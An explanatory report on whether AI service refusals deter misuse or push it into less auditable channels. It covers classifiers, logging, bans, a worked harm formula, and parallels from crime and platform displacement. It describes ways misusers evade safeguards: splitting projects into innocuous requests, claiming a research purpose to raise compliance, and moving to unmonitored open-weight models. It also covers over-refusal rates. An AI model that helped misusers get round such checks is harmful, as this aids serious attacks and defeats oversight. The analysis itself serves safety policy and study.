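# Whether AI refusals prevent misuse or shift it to queries that are harder to audit

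## How AI services refuse requests and what their records show

A refusal is a reply in which an AI system declines to give the help a user has asked for. Companies that run large AI models as online services, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), use refusals to keep people from using the models to cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons. A refusal filter is any mechanism that withholds an answer because of what the request or the answer says. A misuser is a person or group seeking an AI system's help with a harmful project.

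A refusal is easier to observe than what the misuser does next. Some misusers may give up. Others may continue with questions that look harmless, from a new account, or on a model that nobody monitors, which may make their activity harder for investigators to recognise. How often each happens depends partly on how the services work and what records they keep.

This is difficult partly because a question often doesn't reveal its purpose. Suppose someone asks which single part of a building's sprinkler system would, if it failed, leave every floor unprotected. A safety engineer would ask this to decide where to install a backup, while a saboteur would ask it to find out what to break. Both can use exactly the same words, and the correct answer can be the same. Knowledge or tools that serve both legitimate and harmful ends are called dual-use.

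Providers set different limits on dual-use subjects. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page for its strongest generally available models, lists virology, toxicology and drug design among the subjects where a large fraction of requests will trigger a block, and advises against using those models for professional biology research. In computer security, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model family released in July, permits dual-use work such as debugging and human-led searches for weaknesses in code, but prohibits long automated attacks on other people's live systems.

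### The path of one request

A request reaches a hosted model through an app or through an API (application programming interface), which lets a business's own software send text to the provider's model. Either way, the request is tied to an account. An app account usually belongs to one person, while thousands of people may use a business's single API account, so the provider may know the business but not who typed the request. The account can also affect whether the model refuses a request. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model, describes a stricter setting for accounts that the company assesses as higher risk. Under this setting, the model refuses a broader range of security questions.

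An **input classifier** is a program, separate from the main model or attached to it, that scores the text fed to the model for signs of a prohibited subject. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Fable models. They check all input, including files, search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. The service then lets the request through, stops it, or passes it to a weaker model. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked biology request normally goes to an older, less capable Claude model, and the user sees a notice of the switch.

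A block leaves a trace on the customer's side as well as the provider's. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, the software that sent the request usually receives the policy area concerned (for example "cyber" or "bio"), a short explanation, and a count of the text processed. Anthropic also charges for biology requests that it blocks before any answer begins, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get past its safeguards. It does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same point, because it charges only in categories where it measures few false positives, meaning blocks on requests that the filter should have let through. But the biology rule is broad, so the filter may be working as designed when it blocks a toxicologist's routine question, and that block may not count toward the false positive rate.

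**Trained refusal.** A request that passes the input check reaches the model, which may still decline it. Developers train models on examples of requests to turn down, so the refusal behaviour is part of the model itself. The model can use the conversation and any instructions or context that the service adds. It can also answer in part, giving general information but leaving out detail. OpenAI does this training separately from its classifier training so that the model and the classifiers are less likely to fail on the same requests.

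Developers can adjust how readily a model refuses, but reducing needless refusals can let through more unsafe answers, and vice versa. In OpenAI's tests on biology questions, the largest GPT-5.6 model avoided an unsafe answer on 94.3% of the most severe prompts, slightly below the 95.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. It avoided needless refusals on 98.9% of harmless prompts, up from 91.7%. These figures are for the model alone, without the classifiers around it.

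A trained refusal and a classifier block can look much the same to the user. Anthropic labels both "refusal" in the responses it returns to developers, and attaches a policy category to a block that shows which classifier was responsible.

Output classifiers run while the model is writing its answer. OpenAI uses activation classifiers, which monitor the numerical activity inside the model for patterns that tend to precede harmful content. When one appears, the service pauses the text on its way to the user while a separate check decides whether to block it. Providers save money by arranging classifiers in stages. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) screens all traffic with a cheap classifier and sends only suspicious exchanges to more expensive ones. It also scores each answer within its full conversation, because an earlier generation that examined answers in isolation proved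 vulnerable. An output classifier can block an answer after the user has received part of it.

Providers normally keep a copy of each exchange for a limited time. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs of API traffic for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic made 30-day retention a condition of using its most capable models, including for most business customers whose contracts had previously exempted them from retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies this on the grounds that some misuse, such as state-sponsored espionage, becomes visible only when classifiers can compare many requests.

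A refused request therefore also leaves a record, which can include the question, the account it came from and the classifier's result. When automated systems flag a chat as a violation of the usage policy, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven, in both its consumer and commercial products.

**Review.** Software examines the logs first. By default, Anthropic's staff cannot access retained conversations with its most capable models. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled procedure, for example after an automated flag, and the system records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. A separate team handles serious cases. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes investigators who start from automated detections, reports by outside partners or public sources. They reconstruct what a misuser was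 doing and try to identify the person. They then ban the accounts involved and use the findings to improve the classifiers.

**Action against the account.** A provider can warn a user or ban the account. For API customers, Anthropic bases warnings on the amount of violating behaviour across the whole account, so a single bad request from one employee or end user does not necessarily trigger one. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million that the company reported for the previous half-year. Anthropic also bans accounts for breaches of its terms of service and for sign-ups from countries it does not serve, and one person can open many accounts, so neither total is a count of misusers. In the first half of 2026, banned users filed 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans.

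### Single requests and whole projects

Most decisions along this path concern one request or one conversation. An investigator has to work out what somebody is trying to accomplish, perhaps over weeks. The sprinkler question means little alone, but it would look more suspicious next to earlier questions from the same account about one building and the hours when it is empty.

Anthropic and OpenAI both acknowledge that checking requests one at a time can miss misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* states that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, and that checking each interaction separately and then discarding it is not enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes test conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals a harmful intention,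 though the conversation as a whole can. OpenAI tests the model on these conversations with and without a safeguard that combines warning signs from a user's other conversations. This safeguard is a step towards user-level monitoring, which means judging a user's requests together over time.

### Who can see the requests

All of this assumes that the provider receives the requests and keeps them for a while. Under two common arrangements, at least one of those assumptions is false.

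Under zero data retention, the provider does not keep a customer's requests and answers. Businesses such as banks, hospitals and law firms ask for it because their data is confidential. Refusal filters still operate, since the provider's computers have to process the text to produce an answer. Afterwards the provider's staff have no text to review, apart from narrow exceptions such as images that appear to show child sexual abuse. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the safety systems the company had been running under this arrangement evaluate each interaction individually.

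An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that training produces, can be downloaded and run without the developer seeing the requests. Someone who runs one on their own hardware has no account for the developer to suspend. The download includes the model's trained refusals but not a provider's classifiers or logs. The testing firm Artificial Analysis accounts for this difference in its safety index. To simulate how a motivated person would approach each model, the firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026) tests proprietary models through their makers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. If another company hosts an open-weight model as an online service, it can see the requests and may log them under its own rules.

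Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have been introducing Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, respectively, as intermediate options between ordinary logging and zero retention. Both systems use automated monitoring to look for patterns across many requests, while letting customers keep the stored text in their own systems.

| Arrangement | Where the text stays afterwards | Who can read it |
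|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosted service | With the provider or its cloud partner, usually for about 30 days | The provider's software, and its reviewers under set conditions |
| Zero data retention | Nowhere at the provider | The customer, if it keeps its own copy |
| Zero retention with OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | In storage that the customer controls | The customer and automated monitoring; OpenAI's staff receive only the type and severity of an alert |
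| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with customer-held storage | In the customer's own cloud account | The customer, who receives the alerts, and automated monitoring |
| Open-weight model on the user's own machine | Wherever the user chooses | The user |

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that even when a company promises that nobody there can read the data, its software still has to unlock and read the data to scan it. The terms can also change for a particular customer. OpenAI may withdraw zero retention for specific models, with advance written notice, when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Anthropic's *Covered Models* offers eligible businesses zero retention on the Fable models for internal use until the new system is ready, and the company may withdraw the offer in response to misuse.

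### Casual, persistent and skilled misusers

Misusers differ in how hard they try and how much they already know. A casual misuser asks openly, perhaps on impulse, and has no plan if the service refuses. A persistent one keeps trying after a refusal. A skilled one knows enough to break a problem into its technical parts, judge whether an answer is right, and do some of the work without AI. A persistent misuser may know very little, and a skilled one may try once and go elsewhere.

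Providers make similar distinctions when they decide what to guard against. For biology, OpenAI considers whether a model might help novices make a known biological or chemical threat, or help experts modify one. It mainly expects them to try this by persistently probing the model for dual-use information. For cybersecurity, it distinguishes moderately skilled individuals and small groups, who attack many poorly defended targets, from better-resourced attackers such as criminal organisations and mid-sized states. It reserves the most sensitive capabilities for security professionals it trusts, a practice known as trusted access.

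This view of misusers explains why OpenAI worries relatively little about one harmful answer getting through. OpenAI says that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, and that someone trying to make biological weapons would probably need repeated troubleshooting tailored to each step. It hypothesizes that frequent refusals and bans would therefore slow the project down.

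## What the redistribution claim says

Slowing a harmful project helps only if the misuser then stops or fails. According to the redistribution claim, able and persistent misusers often do neither. After a refusal, they turn to other questions, accounts or models. They still get much of the help they wanted, and investigators are less likely to notice them. If so, refusals mostly change where misuse happens, and the undetected harm they add could exceed the harm they prevent.

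Deterrence means that a refused misuser gives up the project, or gives up using AI for it. Displacement means that the misuser pursues the same project by another route, such as a different service, an open-weight model, or more careful questions from the same account. Criminologists often distinguish moving a crime elsewhere from adapting the method to get around an obstacle, and displacement in the broad sense covers both. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (2019) applies that distinction to online crime, where offenders can move with almost no difficulty.

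Displacement doesn't always reduce auditability, which is the chance that someone reviewing the available records would recognise misuse in time to act. A person who loses an account with one hosted service may sign up with another that keeps similar logs, which may hardly change the chance of discovery. Auditability can also fall when the person stays with the same service. Someone who first stated a harmful purpose may start asking only questions that an engineer or a biology student might ask. The misuse then becomes illegible, meaning that a reviewer can no longer read its purpose from the requests.

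### The five premises

The full claim needs all of these to be true:

1. A refused misuser tries another route instead of stopping.
2. That route gives comparable capability.
3. That route is harder to audit.
4. The refusal caused the move, so the misuser would not have hidden anyway.
5. The added undetected harm outweighs the harm prevented among those who stop.

A provider's logs can't show how many misusers keep trying after a refusal, because an account falls out of use whether its owner gave up or left for a competitor. Records of a person's activity across services, such as those on devices police seize after an arrest, would be better evidence. *The safety penalty*, a blog post by the security research group Cisco Talos, asserts that state-sponsored groups banned by providers moved to models they host themselves. The post offers no evidence for this, and a ban is a bigger obstacle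 than a refused request.

Persistence also depends on how much trouble a refusal causes. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose asking experts to estimate how much time would-be attackers would spend on an attempt. People give up when the delay exceeds their patience. Even if most refused misusers stop, the claim could still be true of a skilled minority.

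In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) argues that safeguards will at most force well-funded attackers onto open-weight models. They would then have to supply their own computers and accept results slightly behind those of the best closed models. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe makes a similar point about GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. He reports that many users find it as good or nearly as good as GPT-5.5, and it runs on eight data-centre processors.

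The gap can be wider on long tasks. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) cites a joint British and American government evaluation of Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step cyberattack, while the most capable American systems reached step 28.5. Researchers could test the premise directly by giving similar people the same task by each route and comparing how many finish. If the alternative is much worse, refusals may still push misusers out of sight, but would also make those misusers less dangerous.

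The premise that shifted misuse is harder to audit is easiest to defend for open-weight models that people run privately. Providers can't see any of that use, as Axios points out in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues argue in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025) that misusers can also escape notice on a hosted service by splitting a project into harmless-looking requests.

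Even a misuser with a private model may leave evidence elsewhere, such as traces of a break-in on the victim's network. A test could give investigators the records from each route, mixed with innocent activity, and measure how often they recognise the misuse in time. If they do equally well on both routes, refusals only move misusers from one place where somebody can catch them to another. That would give providers a reason to share warnings with one another, but not to refuse less.

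Refusals give people a reason to hide their purpose. Hadley's organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, tested 27 models with requests related to terrorism. The models fulfilled 17% of requests when the stated purpose was to cause harm, and 42% when it was research, although the technical content was the same. A misuser who learns this has an incentive to leave out their real purpose, which would deprive a later reviewer of that clue.

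But misusers have reasons to hide other than refusals. Police can obtain records, providers ban accounts, and rivals may be watching. Saxe attributes attackers' earlier reluctance to use leading hosted models largely to logging, which could later expose their targets and methods. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* notes that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous biology look like ordinary research. Using several models need not be a response to refusal either, since OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes misusers choosing different models for different stages of their work.

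To test whether refusals, rather than logging and bans, cause misusers to disguise their requests or leave, a provider could change how much it refuses while keeping logging and bans the same, then see whether disguised requests and departures increase. This would be hard to justify for weapons questions. The provider might instead compare two products when one gets a filter a few weeks before the other. If misusers would have hidden anyway, misuse that is hard to audit remains a serious problem, but refusing less won't solve it.

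The redistribution claim assumes that refusals don't reduce harm overall. But even if refusals push some people into hiding, they may stop enough others to outweigh the harm from those who hide. Testing this premise requires estimates of how many misusers fall into each group, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. If the premise is false, only a weaker claim remains, that refusals reduce harm overall but make part of the remaining harm harder to see.

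### Counting undetected successes

A simple formula makes the comparison explicit:

U = N(1 − d)s(1 − q)

Here U is the number of harmful projects that succeed before anyone catches the misuser. N is the number of attempts, d is the share of misusers who give up, s is the success rate among those who continue, and q is the chance that someone catches them before the harm happens. The formula treats success and detection as independent. Since d includes people who abandon AI but continue by hand, U covers only harm done with AI's help.

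Suppose, using invented numbers, that 900 casual and 100 skilled misusers each make one attempt. Without refusals, nobody gives up, 60% would succeed if left alone, and investigators catch half in time. With refusals, 90% of the casual misusers and 5% of the skilled ones give up. Of those who persist, 40% would succeed if left alone, but investigators catch only 10% in time.

| Misusers | U without refusals | U with refusals |
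|---|---|---|
| Casual | 900 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 270 | 900 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 32.4 |
| Skilled | 100 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 | 100 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 34.2 |
| Total | 300 | 66.6 |

Refusals cut undetected successes by 78%, because so many casual misusers give up. But undetected successes by skilled misusers rise by 14%, and their share of the total grows from a tenth to just over half. A critic who studied only skilled misusers would conclude that refusals make things worse, even though the total falls.

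How many people have to give up before refusals reduce the total? Suppose that the same share d gives up in both groups. Refusals make no difference when

1,000 × (1 − d) × 0.4 × 0.9 = 300,

which gives 1 − d = 300/360, or d of about 17%. If more than roughly one misuser in six gives up, undetected successes fall. The threshold is the same for each group taken alone, since both have the same success and detection rates. The casual misusers, at 90%, are far above it, and the skilled ones, at 5%, are below.

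A falling detection rate therefore doesn't prove that harm has increased. In the example, the rate falls from 50% to 10% while undetected successes fall by more than three quarters. Refusals can help even when nobody gives up. If refusals lowered the success rate to 30% instead of 40%, and all 1,000 misusers continued with a 10% chance of detection, U would be 270, still below 300.

Counts of caught misusers are also a poor guide. If investigators catch failed and successful attempts at the same rate, they catch 500 people without refusals and about 19 with refusals. A provider that saw only this drop couldn't tell whether misusers had given up or switched to queries that are harder to audit. In the example, most gave up and the rest became much harder to catch.

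The formula's result also depends heavily on whether refusals cause misusers to hide. Suppose the skilled misusers would have hidden anyway, so that investigators would have caught only 10% of them even without refusals. Their undetected successes without refusals would then be 100 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 54. Refusals would reduce that number to 34.2, which favours refusing, even though the misusers' behaviour after a refusal is the same as in the earlier calculation.

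The value of q can be high even when a monitor is weak. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, considers a monitor with a 5% chance of catching each harmful request. If a biological weapons project needs 100 such requests, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. But this calculation assumes that each request has an independent chance of being caught. A misuser who finds one way of asking that the monitor doesn't recognise may be able to use it for every request, and the provider can't monitor someone who runs an open-weight model privately.

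### When some successes are worse than others

So far every success has counted equally, whether it was a stolen password or an attack on a hospital. Suppose instead that one success by a skilled misuser does w times as much harm as one by a casual misuser. In the invented example, total undetected harm is then 270 + 30w without refusals and 32.4 + 34.2w with them. The two are equal when w is about 57.

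If a skilled success is 10 times as harmful, refusals reduce total harm from 570 to 374 units. If it's 100 times as harmful, refusals increase the total from 3,270 to about 3,452, even though they prevent most of the successes.

Small changes in the assumptions move this threshold a great deal. If an open-weight model gives the skilled misusers the same 60% success rate they would have had without refusals, their undetected successes rise to 51.3, and refusals do net harm once w exceeds about 11. If their success rate falls to 35% instead, their undetected successes drop just below the original 30, and no value of w makes refusals harmful. The threshold could therefore depend more on how much capability skilled misusers lose by using an open-weight model than on any other number.

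Whether a ratio of 57 is realistic depends on the kind of misuse. Redwood Research contrasts biological weapons with cybercrime, where many people already do the work for pay and AI mainly lowers the cost. Redwood suggests that holding cybercrime damage below $100 million might require keeping harmful requests below about 100,000, or about $1,000 of damage per request. In biology, a few hundred requests might contribute to a catastrophe. A single hidden weapons project could therefore do more harm than a filter prevents by stopping thousands of petty frauds.

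The most harmful misusers aren't necessarily the most skilled ones, though. In Redwood Research's biological scenario, a model helps a small team without top expertise past obstacles that would otherwise defeat them. In hacking, too, damage is coming to depend less on skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that lone individuals using AI have sustained campaigns against many victims, which would have needed several skilled operators a year earlier. If refusals stop people like these, the harm prevented in the less skilled group is larger than the example assumes, and w is smaller.

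### The case for each side

The argument for the redistribution claim starts from the dual-use problem. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model asked to write an email has no access to the attachment that would make the email harmful, and that refusing every such email would also block honest businesses. In *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (2025), Glukhov, Han and colleagues argue more generally that harmless-looking answers can add up to harmful knowledge, and that any defence against this makes a model less useful.

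Narayanan and Kapoor think it's much easier to identify misuse afterwards, when an investigator can look at hundreds of requests from one account and may also know that an attack has taken place. On this argument, a provider that refuses a skilled misuser loses a chance to gather evidence and gains only a delay that the misuser can work around. Saxe reaches a related policy conclusion, that defenders should get the most capable models even if attackers sometimes reach them too, partly because hosted models have teams watching for misuse around the clock. Neither work argues for all five premises or shows that refusals cause misusers to hide.

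Clymer and colleagues provide the most careful argument for refusals and the safeguards around them. In their method, a developer pays testers to seek prohibited help, measures how much the safeguards slow them down, and estimates how far that delay would set back a real project. If a novice needs ten weeks with unrestricted help and the safeguards add five, a novice who would quit after twelve weeks never finishes. Expected harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the damage per success, so a long enough delay can keep it below a chosen limit.

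That argument is about novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. It assumes that the number of attempts each year is fixed and that people make the same requests they would have made without safeguards. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but say that a developer can choose cautious values to compensate. Still, the calculation omits misusers who switch to another model. It treats a ban as lost time and omits the chance that an investigator stops the project. The argument therefore supports refusals most strongly in cases where deterrence is already most plausible.

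A second argument for refusals is that they can improve detection. Repeated attempts to get past a refusal are suspicious, so Redwood Research's proposed monitor checks for them as well as for the harmful subject itself. In the formula, this would raise q for misusers who stay on the service.

David Stiefel makes a more practical case in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026). He points out that Anthropic detected and disrupted the misuse described in its latest threat report, then used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. This is good evidence that monitoring sometimes works. It can't show how often, because Anthropic selected the most notable cases it had found, and the report can't include misuse that Anthropic missed.

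Other writers defend a more limited role for refusals. Ng (2026), in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, accepts them for clearly criminal requests, but would emphasize responsible use more than making models safe. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, on refusals in cybersecurity, calls safeguards on individual requests "necessary but not sufficient" without broader controls on the system.

Much of the dispute is over whether skilled misusers would stay on a hosted service that answered freely, ask openly and leave a readable record. The redistribution claim requires that they would. If Saxe is right that logging kept attackers away, a provider that refused less would win back few of the skilled misusers it most wants to watch, while casual misusers would get answers they are now refused.

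## Displacement in crime prevention and content moderation

Police forces and website moderators faced displacement long before AI services did. When a city locks an alley that burglars use, or a website closes an abusive forum, the burglars or forum members can stop or find another way to continue. Researchers have studied these responses for decades, most thoroughly for crimes tied to a place, and more recently for online communities and illegal markets.

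### Types of displacement

Criminologists classify displacement by what changes when a crime is blocked. A burglar who finds one street well guarded may go to another street (spatial displacement), come back at a different hour (temporal), pick a house without an alarm (target), or force the front door because the back is locked (tactical). The burglar may also turn to a different offence, such as shoplifting. Sometimes the offender changes instead, as when a new drug dealer takes over an arrested dealer's customers.

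Prevention can also reduce crime beyond the places and people it targets, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, attribute this to offenders' misjudgements. Offenders don't know how far the new precautions extend, so they avoid places that have none. They may also come to believe certain crimes are no longer worth the effort. A refusal could have the same effect if someone refused one dangerous answer assumes the service will refuse or report every related question.

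Locks, identity checks and similar measures make a particular crime harder, riskier or less rewarding without changing anyone's motives. Criminologists call this situational crime prevention, and refusal filters work on the same principle. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) covered 102 evaluations of such measures in which displacement could be examined. These contained 574 checks, since one evaluation could cover several types of displacement. The evidence pointed to displacement in 26% of the checks and to diffusion of benefits in 27%.

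A guide for police, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, breaks the results down by type. Its figures add up to 572 checks:

| What changed | Checks | Signs of displacement | Signs of diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 | 100 |
| Type of offence | 140 | 36 | 22 |
| Target | 80 | 26 | 19 |
| Method | 49 | 11 | 6 |
| Time | 31 | 11 | 5 |

Diffusion is as common as displacement only because of the results for place. In the other four rows combined, displacement appeared in 28% of checks and diffusion in 17%. This makes the review less reassuring for AI services, because a misuser who rewords a question is changing method, and researchers checked for that only 49 times.

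The counts also don't show how much crime moved. Guerette and Bowers could estimate this for 13 studies. Where crime moved to nearby areas, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction in the targeted area, so prevention still helped on balance. Later reviews pooled the measured effects of policing focused on small, high-crime areas and found that benefits were at least as likely to spread to the surrounding streets as crime was to move there. The reviews share some studies, so they aren't fully independent.

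Some offenders are more likely to move than others. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing expects career criminals to look for another opportunity and opportunists to stop, especially if the alternatives are distant or unfamiliar. In one set of interviews, 43% of burglars said they would look for another opportunity if something prevented a burglary.

### How researchers measure displacement

Researchers usually detect spatial displacement by comparing crime before and after a measure in three places: the area that received it, a ring around that area, and a similar area elsewhere. Suppose that after alleys are locked, burglaries fall from 100 to 60 a year in that area, rise from 80 to 90 in the surrounding ring, and don't change in the comparison area. A quarter of the 40 burglaries no longer committed in the first area may then have moved to the ring, leaving a net reduction of 30.

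This method can easily miss displacement. Offenders may travel beyond the ring, but a larger ring contains so much unrelated crime that a small shift is hard to see. They may also move to a jurisdiction whose records the researchers can't obtain, or switch to offences that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud, so recorded crime falls by more than actual crime.

Changes in offenders' methods are even harder to study, because researchers need to know how each crime happened and may have to wait for offenders to adapt. After one scheme restricted access to the backs of houses, burglars eventually began to use the front more often, but burglary in the area still fell substantially.

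Crime may rise where displacement is expected for some other reason. Two people independently recorded whether each evaluation in Guerette and Bowers's review contained evidence "consistent with" displacement, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing treats the resulting percentages as a general guide. These percentages are least informative about people who move from recorded to unrecorded activity, which is the kind of movement we would expect if refusals shift misuse to queries that are harder to audit.

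### Banned Reddit communities

Online, researchers can sometimes follow the same people from one site to another. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studied two Reddit forums: r/The_Donald, for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. Reddit banned r/Incels in November 2017 and stopped most r/The_Donald users from posting in February 2020. Each community then moved to its own website.

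The researchers compared the 120 days before Reddit acted with the 120 days after, leaving out a transition period around the move. Daily posts fell by 55% for The_Donald and 73% for Incels, relative to each community's earlier average. Both communities also attracted fewer newcomers. The users the researchers could follow had been more active than average on Reddit, and they posted less after moving.

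Activity shrank, but in one community it also became more extreme. The researchers matched 8,651 The_Donald users across the two sites by looking for identical usernames. Among those who had written toxic posts in both periods, the share of posts that Google's software rated as toxic rose by about 32% on average. Among the matched Incels users, who numbered only 286, the rise was about 10% and not statistically significant.

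If the 32% increase applied to everyone on The_Donald's new site, the number of toxic posts would still have fallen by about 40%, since 0.45 × 1.32 is 0.59. But a smaller, angrier community could do more damage than a large one. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say whether the trade-off is worthwhile, because the link between posts and real-world harm is unclear.

Both communities remained visible to anyone who visited their new sites, partly because the researchers had picked communities that moved to public websites. They did so because a community scattered across private channels would have been much harder to study. Their results therefore can't show how often a ban drives people into private channels.

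### Dark-web drug markets

Dark-web markets are websites where people buy drugs and other illegal goods, mainly with Bitcoin. They are reachable only through anonymity software. Bitcoin payments are public, so researchers can follow traders if they can work out which payment addresses belong to the same person.

*Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) used these records to study 24 market closures. Police raids caused nine, and in 12 the operators disappeared with their customers' money. Total trade across the markets recovered within nine days on average, with a median of three. Five days after a closure, the number of returning users trading on another market was 85% of the number expected without the closure.

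The 85% refers to regular users. About 38% of all users made only a single transaction, and many casual customers may well have stopped trading after a closure. The median user who moved to another market had traded about $3,883, ten times as much as the median user who didn't, so closures could remove many people from the trade without much reducing its volume. Some users who seemed to quit may have continued with new payment addresses that the researchers couldn't link to them.

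A recovery in trade is weak evidence about whether police can still identify the traders. In *Lost in the Dream?*, van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018) came closer to measuring this. In July 2017 the FBI closed AlphaBay, a leading market. Dutch police had secretly taken over another market, Hansa, and ran it for 27 days, collecting information about its users before closing it too. The researchers examined all 220 sellers who registered on a third site, Dream Market, that July and August. They searched older markets for the same usernames and encryption keys, which sellers use to prove who they are.

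The researchers traced 131 of the sellers to AlphaBay, Hansa or both. Two-thirds of these had taken no noticeable steps to hide, while the others had changed their username, their key or both. The researchers found no history for the remaining 89. Some may have been new to the trade, and others may have discarded their old identities along with the reputations that brought them customers. The share of sellers who had made themselves untraceable could therefore be between zero and 40%.

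van Wegberg and Verburgh suspect that the undercover operation at Hansa made sellers more cautious than the ordinary closure of AlphaBay did. Only about 2% of the new sellers had come from Hansa alone. But Hansa was also a much smaller market, which could explain the low number. If they are right, covert surveillance gave sellers a stronger reason to hide than the loss of a market did. By analogy, an AI provider's logging could do more than its refusals to make misusers disguise themselves.

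### DDoS-for-hire services

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Some services sell these attacks for a few dollars a month, so their customers need little technical skill. Police have seized the services' websites several times. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) found that many alternatives remained after the FBI seized 15 of them in December 2018.

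*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured a later and larger campaign of two operations. In December 2022, police seized the websites of 48 services, about half of those then operating. Twenty-five returned, typically within a day. In May 2023, police seized 11 services, nine of them for the second time, and all 11 returned.

Customers returned more slowly than the websites did. The sites that returned after the first operation had 80–90% fewer visits than the originals, even though most kept nearly the same name. Attacks worldwide fell by 20–40%, but only for about six weeks. Some of that decline may have been seasonal, because attacks often decrease around Christmas. The second operation had no clear effect on the number of attacks.

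The researchers attribute the recovery mainly to new, smaller services. Criminologists would call this a change of offender, because others met the demand that the closed services had left. Visits to the sites that returned collapsed even though attacks went back to their normal number, so visits to individual services are a poor guide to the total.

Most customers did little to conceal themselves. Only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through public proxies, which hide a visitor's internet address. The trade had become more scattered, though. In 2016 Hack Forums, then the largest hacking forum, closed the section where these services advertised, and sellers moved to separate channels on the chat apps Discord and Telegram. Vu and colleagues could still observe much of this activity but had to collect messages from 52 Telegram channels.

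From December 2017 to June 2018, British police also bought search advertisements warning people who looked for attack services that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped increasing during this period, while attacks on other countries continued to rise. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended. A refusal that warns of legal consequences might likewise deter some people, though perhaps only while they keep seeing the warning.

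### What carries over to AI services

Switching AI services is at least as easy as switching drug markets, since opening a new account or downloading a model may take only minutes. The online cases therefore support the idea that many committed misusers will try another route and that casual misusers are more likely to give up.

AI misusers, however, may lose less by moving than these groups did. A forum needs an audience, and a drug seller needs customers who trust the seller's name, but someone who asks a model for technical help can work alone. Refusals may therefore not reduce misuse as sharply as activity fell after the Reddit communities moved.

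On the other hand, a misuser who leaves a leading hosted model may have to accept a weaker one, such as Kimi K3, whereas a drug buyer can usually find the same product on another market.

The comparison is also limited because police or platforms in these online cases closed a whole venue or shut most people out of it, while a refusal usually leaves the misuser's account open. The misuser's easiest response is often to ask differently on the same service, so studies of people moving between websites may miss the most common form of displacement.

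Researchers have rarely measured how displacement affects investigators' ability to recognise offenders, but the American market for commercial sex offers some evidence. In April 2018, federal authorities seized backpage.com, the largest platform in that market, and a new law against online sex trafficking took effect. According to *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, many platforms then moved overseas and the market fragmented. The report also found that gathering tips and evidence against those who control or use the platforms "has become more difficult" (quoted in The New Republic).

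The seizure and the law came within days of each other, so nobody can separate their effects, according to *Online Sex Trafficking Market Has Evolved Since 2018, GAO Report Reveals*, by the investigative news organisation OCCRP. Most of the advertisements remained on websites that anyone could visit, so investigators could still see the market, but they had more trouble building cases against the people behind it. Investigators could face the same difficulty when someone who misuses AI moves to another hosted service, if that service keeps logs but is slow to share them or is outside the investigators' jurisdiction.

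## How far refusals reduce access to capability

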